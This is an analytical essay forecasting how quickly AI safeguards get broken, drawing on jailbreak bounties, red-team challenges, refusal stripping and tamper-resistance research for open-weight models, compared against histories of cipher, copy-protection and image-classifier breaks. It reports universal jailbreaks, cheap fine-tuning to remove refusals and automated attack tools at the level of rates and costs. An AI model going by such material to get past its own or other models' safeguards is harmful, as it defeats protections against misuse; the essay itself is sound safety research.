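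Suppose half of all new schemes have a fatal weakness, and an expert who spends a year on a weak scheme has a 10 percent chance of finding it. If one expert has worked full-time on a scheme for ten years without finding a weakness, the chance that it is weak has fallen from 50 to 26 percent. A scheme of the same age on which experts have spent only one year in total still has a 47 percent chance of being weak, so it has earned much less trust.

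Contests focus analysts' attention by shortening the list of candidates. The contest for the hash function SHA-3 went from 51 submissions to 14 and then to five finalists. If the same analysts had divided their time evenly, each finalist would have received about ten times as much attention as each original submission. But Bernstein points out that contests also attract designs that nobody would otherwise have proposed, so it is unclear whether each design gets more analysis than it would outside a contest.

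Even finalists may get less attention than users assume. In the AES contest, NIST set the deadline for final comments nine months after it named the five finalists. A group of European cryptographers complained that the work on the finalists' security had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES in the 1970s.

In the second phase of the eSTREAM contest, the organizers asked for extra analysis of 10 of the 27 candidates. F-FCSR and Rabbit were not among the ten, but both reached the final selection. Cryptographers broke F-FCSR soon afterward using 13 megabytes of its output, while Rabbit kept its place, so the lack of extra attention before selection doesn't fully explain why F-FCSR was broken so soon.

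Bernstein suggests that contests should record which lines of attack experts consider unexplored. Users would learn more from that record than from a scheme's age. Experts often see danger before anyone has a working attack, as they did with MD5, because a new scheme resembles one that has already failed.

Defenders can also pay people to attack their safeguards. Anthropic ran a bounty program that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests. Participants had to make a model protected by a prototype of the classifiers give detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded.

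In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time.

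The safeguard in the bounty program held for at least two months, and the one in the public challenge held for five days. The results are close when measured by effort, with no successes in 3,000 hours of the bounty program and one or two in 3,700 hours of the challenge. The comparison is rough because the questions differed and the bounty program's prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Participants in the public challenge could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the instructions, which is slower and much more difficult.

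### Whether the defender can make repairs

Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public challenge so that everyone attacked the same system. In normal use, it could have investigated people who kept setting off the classifiers and updated the classifiers once it learned of a weakness.

Hosted models can still be broken after repairs. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the time its experts needed for biological misuse requests rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

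In the 10-minute case, the expert found and used a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later model required a new technique, so part of the 40-fold rise reflects the difference between looking up an attack and inventing one. Closing publicly known weaknesses still helps, because it stops everyone who can only copy existing attacks. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

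Two models are too few to establish a trend, and other differences between models are nearly as large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies gave approximate times to a break for recent models from different providers and for different topics on the same model.

| Comparison | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
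| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, different topics | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours, for biological misuse |

So a provider can truthfully report that its safeguards last for hours, even while users on social media get harmful answers on other subjects within minutes. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards and says more capable models are only slightly harder to break. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a science test explained about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

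Anthropic's classifiers are a well-documented example of repair. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found through further testing that some attacks got past the earlier design, so they built a replacement that judges each answer together with the request that prompted it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the earlier design in 695,000 queries (one per 53,000) and two in the replacement in 226,000 (one per 113,000). The improvement may be real, but if the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the replacement about a quarter of the time.

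Four of the weaknesses in the earlier design were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The replacement had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. These figures include only the hours of people who succeeded, so they understate the effort required, just as averaging the lifetimes of only the broken ciphers understates how long ciphers last.

The same team later built a cheaper version. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version went through more than 1,700 hours of testing without one. On its own, that is weak evidence of progress, because at the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a system would have a 63 percent chance of getting through 1,700 hours without one. The final version also had the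 lowest rate of serious weaknesses per query of all the systems tested, which is stronger evidence.

Getting past a safeguard can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two techniques of the kind that had worked against the earlier classifiers to a model answering difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32 percent with the other. They expect that attackers can probably find a jailbreak that preserves more of the model's ability.

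Repair changes which interval matters. Denuvo bought time by renewing its protection with each game, and a hosted model's provider can do so much more often. If attackers need an average time b to break each repaired version, and the provider needs an average time r to notice and fix the break, then

share of time exposed = r / (b + r)

If each version lasts 30 days before it is broken and the provider takes two days to fix it, the model is exposed about 6 percent of the time. If attackers learn to break each version in three days, exposure rises to 40 percent unless the provider also fixes breaks faster. The formula optimistically assumes that the provider finds out about every break. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, the repair time r is infinite, so long-run exposure is 100 percent.

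Attackers keep getting faster. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure such as seven hours of expert time is a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength when software can do some of the searching for jailbreaks.

### What an attempt costs

Carlini typically took a few hours to break an image-classifier defense, but few other experts chose to spend that time. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether AI agents could break these defenses instead. An agent receives a description of a defense and its code, and must produce altered images that fool the classifier. It gets no further human help.

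The benchmark contains 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 exercises from a self-study course, whose teachers rewrote published defenses to make them easy to analyze. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the research implementations. The agent that did best on the research implementations broke 21 percent of them and 54 percent of the exercises.

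Since the exercises were based on real defenses, much of the gap probably comes from the research code, which is often messy and poorly documented. An agent has to understand that code before it can attack the defense. Some of the defenses already had published breaks, but giving the agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success on the benchmark isn't a definitive break, because they may have run some defenses with poor settings.

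These scores are from March 2025 and are well out of date. The newest model on the benchmark's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

Newer evidence shows agents improving quickly at attacking realistic computer networks. In its 2025 report, AISI described a simulated network with nine stages, in which models increasingly completed the first but rarely the second or third. A year later it built a harder one, based on a company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, which both OpenAI models solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours and that AISI had expected the test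 to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same help.

Breaking into a network is a different task from breaking an AI safeguard or a cipher, but AI has been finding weaknesses in ciphers too. Anthropic's AI largely found the attack that ended HAWK in July 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, which is potentially much more serious.

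The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have been there from the start. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies say they are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies still moved up their plans to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They told the US government before they told the public, and they have not published their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

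These discoveries are hard to include in a record of break intervals because they have no public date or named scheme. No one has publicly demonstrated them, so the affected schemes count as unbroken under the definition used for the other ciphers, although two companies know of weaknesses in them. Leaving the discoveries out would therefore make the schemes look stronger than they are. If laboratories often withhold what their models find, public records will increasingly overstate how long defenses last.

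### Why old intervals may be too long

In simplified form, the hazard for a defense is

hazard = serious attempts per month × chance that an attempt succeeds

Past break rates reflect how rarely experts made serious attempts. If AI made attempts ten times as frequent, and each was as likely to succeed as before, the break rate would rise tenfold and the median lifetime would fall to a tenth. Schemes that survived the first round of NIST's 2017 contest later broke at about 0.5 percent a month, a rate at which half would last nearly 12 years. At ten times that rate, half would last about 14 months.

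Nobody has measured whether ten is the right multiple, and it would differ between defenses. If an attack depends on a long chain of ideas, as Bernstein allows, ten times as many attempts may not find it ten times as fast. If a scheme has no weakness, extra attempts won't break it. People can already remove refusal training from open-weight models in minutes, so cheaper labor can't shorten its lifetime by much.

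AI companies can slow the spread of inexpensive AI help with attacks by restricting what their models will do. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But in July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the gap is similar for other kinds of attack, restrictions on hosted models will delay outsiders by months rather than years.

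### Testing before release

Cheap attacks also help defenders, who can run them on a safeguard before releasing it. Many image-classifier defenses failed because their designers had tested them poorly, and an expert could have broken some of them within hours. An agent that does an expert's work for a few dollars would let every designer run expert-level tests, even those who don't know an expert.

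Testing defenses before release could greatly reduce early breaks. In the earlier hypothetical group of flimsy and sturdy defenses, 26 percent broke in the first month. If tests had caught 80 percent of the flimsy ones and the designers had withdrawn them, only 10 percent of the released defenses would have broken in that month. The rate falls because fewer flimsy defenses are released, even though no individual defense is stronger. Designers might do even better by repairing the flimsy defenses instead of withdrawing them.

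Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar case for testing their models on cryptography, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Early discovery helps only when defenders have something safer to switch to. Users of the affected cryptography can switch to the post-quantum standards, but a developer whose open-weight model fails a test has to delay the release, remove the dangerous knowledge or accept the risk.

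Testing before release can also use only the attackers available at the time. In its 2025 report, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles at least every eight months, and in May 2026 it reported that the pace had increased. If agents that attack AI safeguards improve even at the slower eight-month rate, two years after a model's release they will handle tasks eight times as long as those the developer's test agents could handle. A hosted model's provider can repeat the test with each new generation of agents and fix the weaknesses they find, but an open-weight model's developer can only use the results to improve the next release.

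## What the historical rates predict for open-weight safeguards

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot repair the safeguards afterwards, so it has to judge beforehand how long they will last. The histories of ciphers, game copy protection and image-classifier defenses each provide a rough estimate of the chance that attackers will publicly break a new defense within a month, six months, a year or three years.

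### What each field predicts

| Reference class | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions to NIST's 2017 contest | 6% (2–14%) | 15% (10–22%) | 28% (19–40%) | 45% (33–57%) |
| Denuvo games, 2014–2022 | 16% (9–24%) | 54% (43–65%) | 74% (65–83%) | 97% (75–100%) |
| Image-classifier defenses that an expert attacked | 15% (8–29%) | 59% (35–84%) | 77% (54–94%) | 85% (72–95%) |

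The cipher row covers all 69 submissions, including any that nobody seriously attacked. The one-month and three-year figures are based on counts of broken submissions, at least four within weeks and 31 by the end of 2020. The two figures in between assume that each unbroken submission had a constant 2.8 percent chance of being broken each month.

The figures for games come from the three known points on their survival curve. None of these points is much later than a year, so the three-year figure assumes that pirates kept cracking games at the same rate. If they stopped, the three-year figure would be 75 percent.

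For image classifiers, the dates of the breaks depend heavily on when one or two papers came out, so the row needs a model:

chance of a break by month t = s × (1 − exp(−ht))

Here s is the share of defenses that an expert can break at all, and h is the monthly rate at which experts break those defenses. The range runs from the lowest estimates among the groups that experts re-tested (s = 0.73, h = 0.11) to the highest (s = 0.95, h = 0.36). The central values, s = 0.85 and h = 0.2, are a judgment.

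The ranges for ciphers and games account only for chance variation. They are based on the assumptions that breaks are independent and that the future will resemble the recorded period. The second assumption proved wrong for games as soon as pirates found a general bypass.

### Testing the classes on three AI safeguards

Circuit breakers, TAR and RepNoise lasted 46, 131 and 201 days before they were broken. The next table gives the chance that each would have broken within that time if it had failed at the rate of each comparison class. The cipher figures use a constant rate of 2.8 percent a month.

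| Safeguard | Ciphers | Games | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, 46 days | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| TAR, 131 days | 11% | 46% | 49% |
| RepNoise, 201 days | 17% | 57% | 62% |

If the three breaks were independent, the chance of seeing all of them would be about 1 in 1,300 at the cipher rate, and 6 or 7 percent at the rates for copy protection and image-classifier defenses. Ciphers therefore seem to break much too slowly to be a good guide to how long open-weight safeguards last.

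This test favors fast classes, since a class that predicted instant failure would pass it perfectly. A fairer one also gives credit for the time the safeguards held. They lasted 12.4 months between them, and with a constant hazard λ the probability of those exact intervals is proportional to

λ<sup>3</sup> × exp(−12.4λ)

The likelihood of the three newer safeguards' record is 25 times as high at 0.12 breaks a month, a typical rate for the games, as at the cipher rate of 0.028. At 0.2 a month, the central rate for image classifiers, it is 43 times as high as at the cipher rate. It is close to zero at the rate at which well-known models lose ordinary refusal training, which is far too fast to fit the record. People strip refusals with existing methods, while someone had to work out how to attack each of the three newer safeguards.

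The evidence against the cipher rate is weaker than these ratios suggest, because Qi and colleagues broke two of the three safeguards in the same paper. Counting those two breaks as one event, at the longer of their two intervals, raises the chance of the observed results under the cipher rate from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 150.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for the comparison. These three safeguards are in the record because somebody broke them, whereas the cipher rate includes submissions that held. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites about 25 papers on training methods meant to resist tampering or keep a model from relearning what it has unlearned. At the cipher rate, about four of 25 methods would be broken within 201 days. The record has at least three, which is roughly in line with that rate.

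Most of the other methods have probably survived because no determined outsider has tried to break them. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same attacks on a range of such defenses, which either gave little protection or badly damaged the model. So the cipher rate may describe the average published method reasonably well, but it is too slow for a method that experts attack. A safeguard on a popular open-weight model would draw such attacks, because many people would want to remove it.

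### Forecasts for three kinds of safeguard

The forecasts below are for a well-known model whose weights anyone can download.

| Safeguard | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 85% (60–97%) | 97% (85–99%) | 99% (95–100%) | Over 99% |
| Circuit-level safeguard | 13% (3–30%) | 56% (15–88%) | 80% (28–99%) | 95% (45–99%) |
| Dangerous material left out of training | 3% (0–15%) | 15% (0–61%) | 24% (0–85%) | 45% (0–100%) |

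Refusal training counts as broken when someone publishes a version of the model that answers most harmful requests and keeps most of the original's ability. Of the seven models with usable dates, three reportedly lost their refusals within just over two weeks. Most of the longer intervals are upper limits, set by when researchers published, and Kimi K3 has no confirmed break date after four months. The percentages are a judgment based on that record, and the one-month figure would be higher for models small enough to run on a home computer.

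The central estimates for circuit-level safeguards include SEAM, the self-destructing safeguard, as a fourth break at 17 months. That makes four breaks in 29 months of combined life, or 0.14 a month. This rate implies a 99 percent chance of a break within three years, lowered to 95 percent in the table in case a new design turns out to be sound. On a stricter reading, SEAM is unbroken, which lowers the rate to 0.10 a month and the one-year chance of a break from 80 to 71 percent. The low ends of the ranges come from the ciphers, using their steady rate of 2.8 percent a month for the first year and the 45 percent of submissions broken within three years. The high ends come from the fastest image-classifier rate.

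For models that never learned the dangerous material, the only claim old enough to use is that of *Deep Ignorance*, which has stood for almost 16 months. Jeffreys's method, applied to no breaks in 16 months, gives

chance of a break within t months = 1 − √(16 / (16 + t))

The results happen to be close to those for ciphers, but the ranges are so wide that they rule out almost nothing, and a single new attack paper would change the whole row.

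In these figures, a safeguard also counts as broken only if an outsider restores the missing knowledge with far less training than the designers said it would take. Restoring it with as much training as they said doesn't refute their claim. A developer that needs the knowledge to stay out altogether should expect the safeguard to fail much sooner, since Maiwald and colleagues restored the knowledge in their protein models for less than $80 in the same study that first measured the filter.

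Attack work is getting cheaper as AI agents take it over, which pushes up the last two rows in particular.

### Forecasts that other people have published

No published forecast appears to give the chance that a safeguard breaks within a set time. The closest is an essay on biological risk, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which assumes that people can undo any safeguard by training the model further. It forecasts the cost of doing so and discusses how long attackers will be unable to afford it.

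The essay uses two rates at which that price might fall. Better hardware makes computing about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Better algorithms bring the combined rate to about 4.2 times a year, though progress in algorithms comes in jumps and may not continue at that pace. If undoing a safeguard costs C today, an attacker can spend B, and costs fall by a factor g each year, the safeguard stays out of reach for

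years = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

To keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must cost about $700,000 to undo today if that cost falls at the faster rate, or $27,000 if it falls at the slower one. The essay estimates that 10,000 steps of training against *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, far below either figure. An attacker with only $100 could afford the same training in six months at the faster rate or two years at the slower one.

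Those $200 are for a model with 7 billion parameters, and larger ones should cost more. The essay assumes that the cost of removal grows with the number of parameters N as

C = C<sub>0</sub> × (N / N<sub>0</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is the known cost at size N<sub>0</sub>. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to tamper with. Starting from $200 at 7 billion parameters, reaching $700,000 would require k to be about 3.5 for a model of 70 billion parameters and about 1.8 for one of 700 billion.

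When the essay appeared, its author knew of no measurements of k. The protein models of Maiwald and colleagues now provide a rough one. Restoring their largest model took three to six times as much computation as restoring one about a fifth of its size, which puts k between 0.7 and 1.2. At k = 1, tampering with the 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000, and at the faster rate an attacker with $10,000 could afford it after six months. This is a very large extrapolation from small protein models, but it does not support the idea that size alone will make removal unaffordable.

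After the circuit-breakers paper appeared in June 2024, a research funder known as Davidad, then at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of the year. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, bettors gave a 4 percent chance that three respected experts would say by then that this had happened, according to one surviving copy of the page for *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024). The following year, AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

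The discussion under that question shows why optimism was reasonable at the time. One participant wrote that language models looked much easier to make robust than image classifiers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reported that three models based partly on circuit breakers were still unbroken in a contest with about 500 registrants. Another participant pointed out that these models also refused to explain how to grow roses. The question covered only hosted models, which are easier to protect than open-weight models.

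A second question, Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, does cover open weights. It is based on one of about 30 questions that Carlini (2024) published in *You should forecast the future of AI* to get people to commit to numerical forecasts. Bettors predict when a leading open-weight model will resist attack about as well as ordinary software such as Linux or Chrome does. They gave this a 22 percent chance by the start of 2026, 51 percent by the start of 2027 and 83 percent by the start of 2030. Only about seven people had bet, so these figures are little more than a few people's opinions. The start of 2027 is less than a month away, and simple techniques still get past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time.

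*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These forecasts help estimate the harm at stake when safeguards fail, but they don't predict how soon safeguards will fail.

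### Objections to the comparison

A cipher either meets its numerical security target or misses it, although the result is not always clear-cut, since 13 of Bernstein's 33 breaks rest on estimates. An AI safeguard can fail slightly, but the early breaks of circuit breakers and RepNoise were so complete that any sensible threshold would count them.

The objection is much stronger for filtered training data. Knowledge returns gradually as an attacker trains the model further, and the cost essay concedes that "there's no clean moment where a safeguard 'breaks'". This makes the filtering forecast the least meaningful of the three. A curve showing how much ability returns for a given amount of money would be more informative than a date.

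Another objection is that circuit breakers, TAR and RepNoise were research prototypes that small teams built on small models. A large company could spend far more on training and testing a safeguard. There is hardly any evidence yet on whether that would help. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training.

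Some evidence on filtering in a commercial model is discouraging. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, it filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biological datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. After both had been trained to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data is far milder than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results are compatible. But commercial developers want to sell models that are good at biology, which gives them reason to filter less, and a product's safeguard could easily be weaker than the research prototype.

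A safeguard that is expensive to break may still deter people, depending on who the attacker is. Assembling the right training data takes expertise, and Wallace and colleagues judged that a novice would not have enough to build some of their biology datasets. But anyone who can afford to produce a biological weapon in a laboratory is unlikely to give up over a $10,000 computing bill, according to the cost essay. Cost therefore deters casual attackers more than serious ones, and only until somebody shares an altered copy of the model.

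Finally, defenses may improve. They already have in one respect, since the best ones now resist thousands of steps of further training, up from a few. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates filtering as one of the two most important techniques available, but warns that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes. Hosted models have improved too, though Davies reports that open-weight ones are about 15 times easier to compromise.

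If a new method made tampering ten times as expensive, falling costs would erase that gain in about 19 months at the essay's faster rate, or in nearly seven years at the slower one. The history of ciphers isn't encouraging either, because new designs failed in their first year about as often in 2018 as they had twenty years earlier. Improvement is most likely to come from a fundamentally different approach, as filtering was, and the historical rates are of little use in predicting when the next one will appear.

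### When a break stops mattering

A crack that appears more than twelve weeks after a game's release costs the publisher almost nothing. Breaking a model's safeguards may also matter less as the model ages, because attackers move on to better models. If a rival publishes an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, removing the older model's safeguards gives attackers little they couldn't get from the rival's.

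How soon that happens depends on how fast rivals catch up. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The only two bettors on Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* expect a lag of 9.3 months for 2027. Rival open-weight models are usually closer to each other than to the best hosted ones, so nine months is a generous guess for how long a leading open-weight model stays ahead of its open competitors.

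With a constant hazard λ, the protection that a safeguard can be expected to provide during a useful lifetime of W months is

months protected = (1 − exp(−λW)) / λ

The next table applies this formula to refusal training and circuit-level safeguards, using the central rates from the forecasts. The figures for filtering come from the filtering forecast in the same way.

| Safeguard | Protected out of 9 months | Protected out of 36 months |
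|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.5 months (6%) | 0.5 months (1%) |
| Circuit-level safeguard | 5.2 months (58%) | 7.3 months (20%) |
| Dangerous material left out of training | 8.0 months (89%) | 25.7 months (71%) |

A circuit-level safeguard is therefore quite valuable if the model stays relevant for nine months, but much less so if it stays relevant for three years. Refusal training gives almost no protection against determined misuse in either case, although it still stops people from misusing the model as released.

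The nine-month column assumes that the older model becomes less important once a newer one has made the same help available to everybody, but the danger remains. Instructions that would help a novice make a known pathogen are as harmful in year three as in month one. For that kind of knowledge, the useful lifetime ends when society has better defenses, such as faster vaccines or stricter screening of DNA orders. The cost essay likewise treats safeguards as a way to gain time for building those defenses. It gives three years as an example of how long that might take, but nobody has shown that three years would be enough.

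The outlook is better for hacking. A model that can exploit today's software becomes less useful as companies fix the flaws it can find, provided defenders have models at least as good.

### Releasing a model on the assumption that its safeguards will fail

When preparing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues, all OpenAI employees, tried to find out how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build a model of the same quality from scratch.

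Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's score on a general science test did not drop. The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared it with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create a known threat.

| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
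|---|---|
| Four biology tests used by OpenAI | One point better than o3 on one, worse on the other three |
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About level with o3 on average |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before the training, below o3 |
| Simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

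Much of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing. The model had little to gain in hacking, because the original version had never refused those tasks and its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help already available from open-weight models, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

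This approach makes the date of the break almost irrelevant. If a model is dangerous for 36 months and its refusals last two weeks, its risk is very close to that of the stripped version, which the test measures. A developer could give a circuit-level safeguard some credit, but at the forecast rate the model would still be exposed about 80 percent of the time.

The researchers may not have found the most dangerous version of gpt-oss, because they had limited training data and gave the model fairly simple tools. They suggest that restoring the filtered documents could add further ability. They also used the methods of 2025, and anyone can still download the model and try newer ones. But they did not give rival models the same training, which makes those rivals look safer than they are and gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it is.

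Comparing a new model only with those already available can also hide a gradual rise in capability. Suppose each of ten successive releases is 3 percent more capable than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but the tenth is 34 percent more capable than the model that preceded the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this drift and recommend judging a model's absolute danger as well. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace, in which case a developer following a test like theirs would not publish.

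Few other developers have reported doing anything similar. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten model families and found published tests of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss. For six of the families, developers described some selection of training data for safety, often in a few sentences. No developer mentioned releasing a model in stages. The review covers documents available in October 2025, and developers may have run tests they didn't report. Since then, Moonshot has reported reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro itself, which is also a way to plan for the refusals to fail.

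The UK AI Security Institute recommends worst-case tests of this kind before any open-weight release, run by auditors with full access to the model. Özcan and colleagues propose tying the degree of openness to demonstrated safety, so that a developer would publish the weights only after showing it can manage the risks.

The break intervals give an idea of how long such a demonstration would take. Suppose a developer first gives the weights to selected outside experts and invites them to break the safeguard. If they work as fast as the people who broke the earlier circuit-level safeguards, they would find a break only about 6 percent of the time in two weeks, the period Z.ai allowed its security partners for GLM-5.3, and 56 percent of the time in six months. But a six-month wait could use up most of a model's lead over its open competitors, and Özcan and colleagues point out that no common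 standard stops a rival from publishing a similar model with minimal testing in the meantime.
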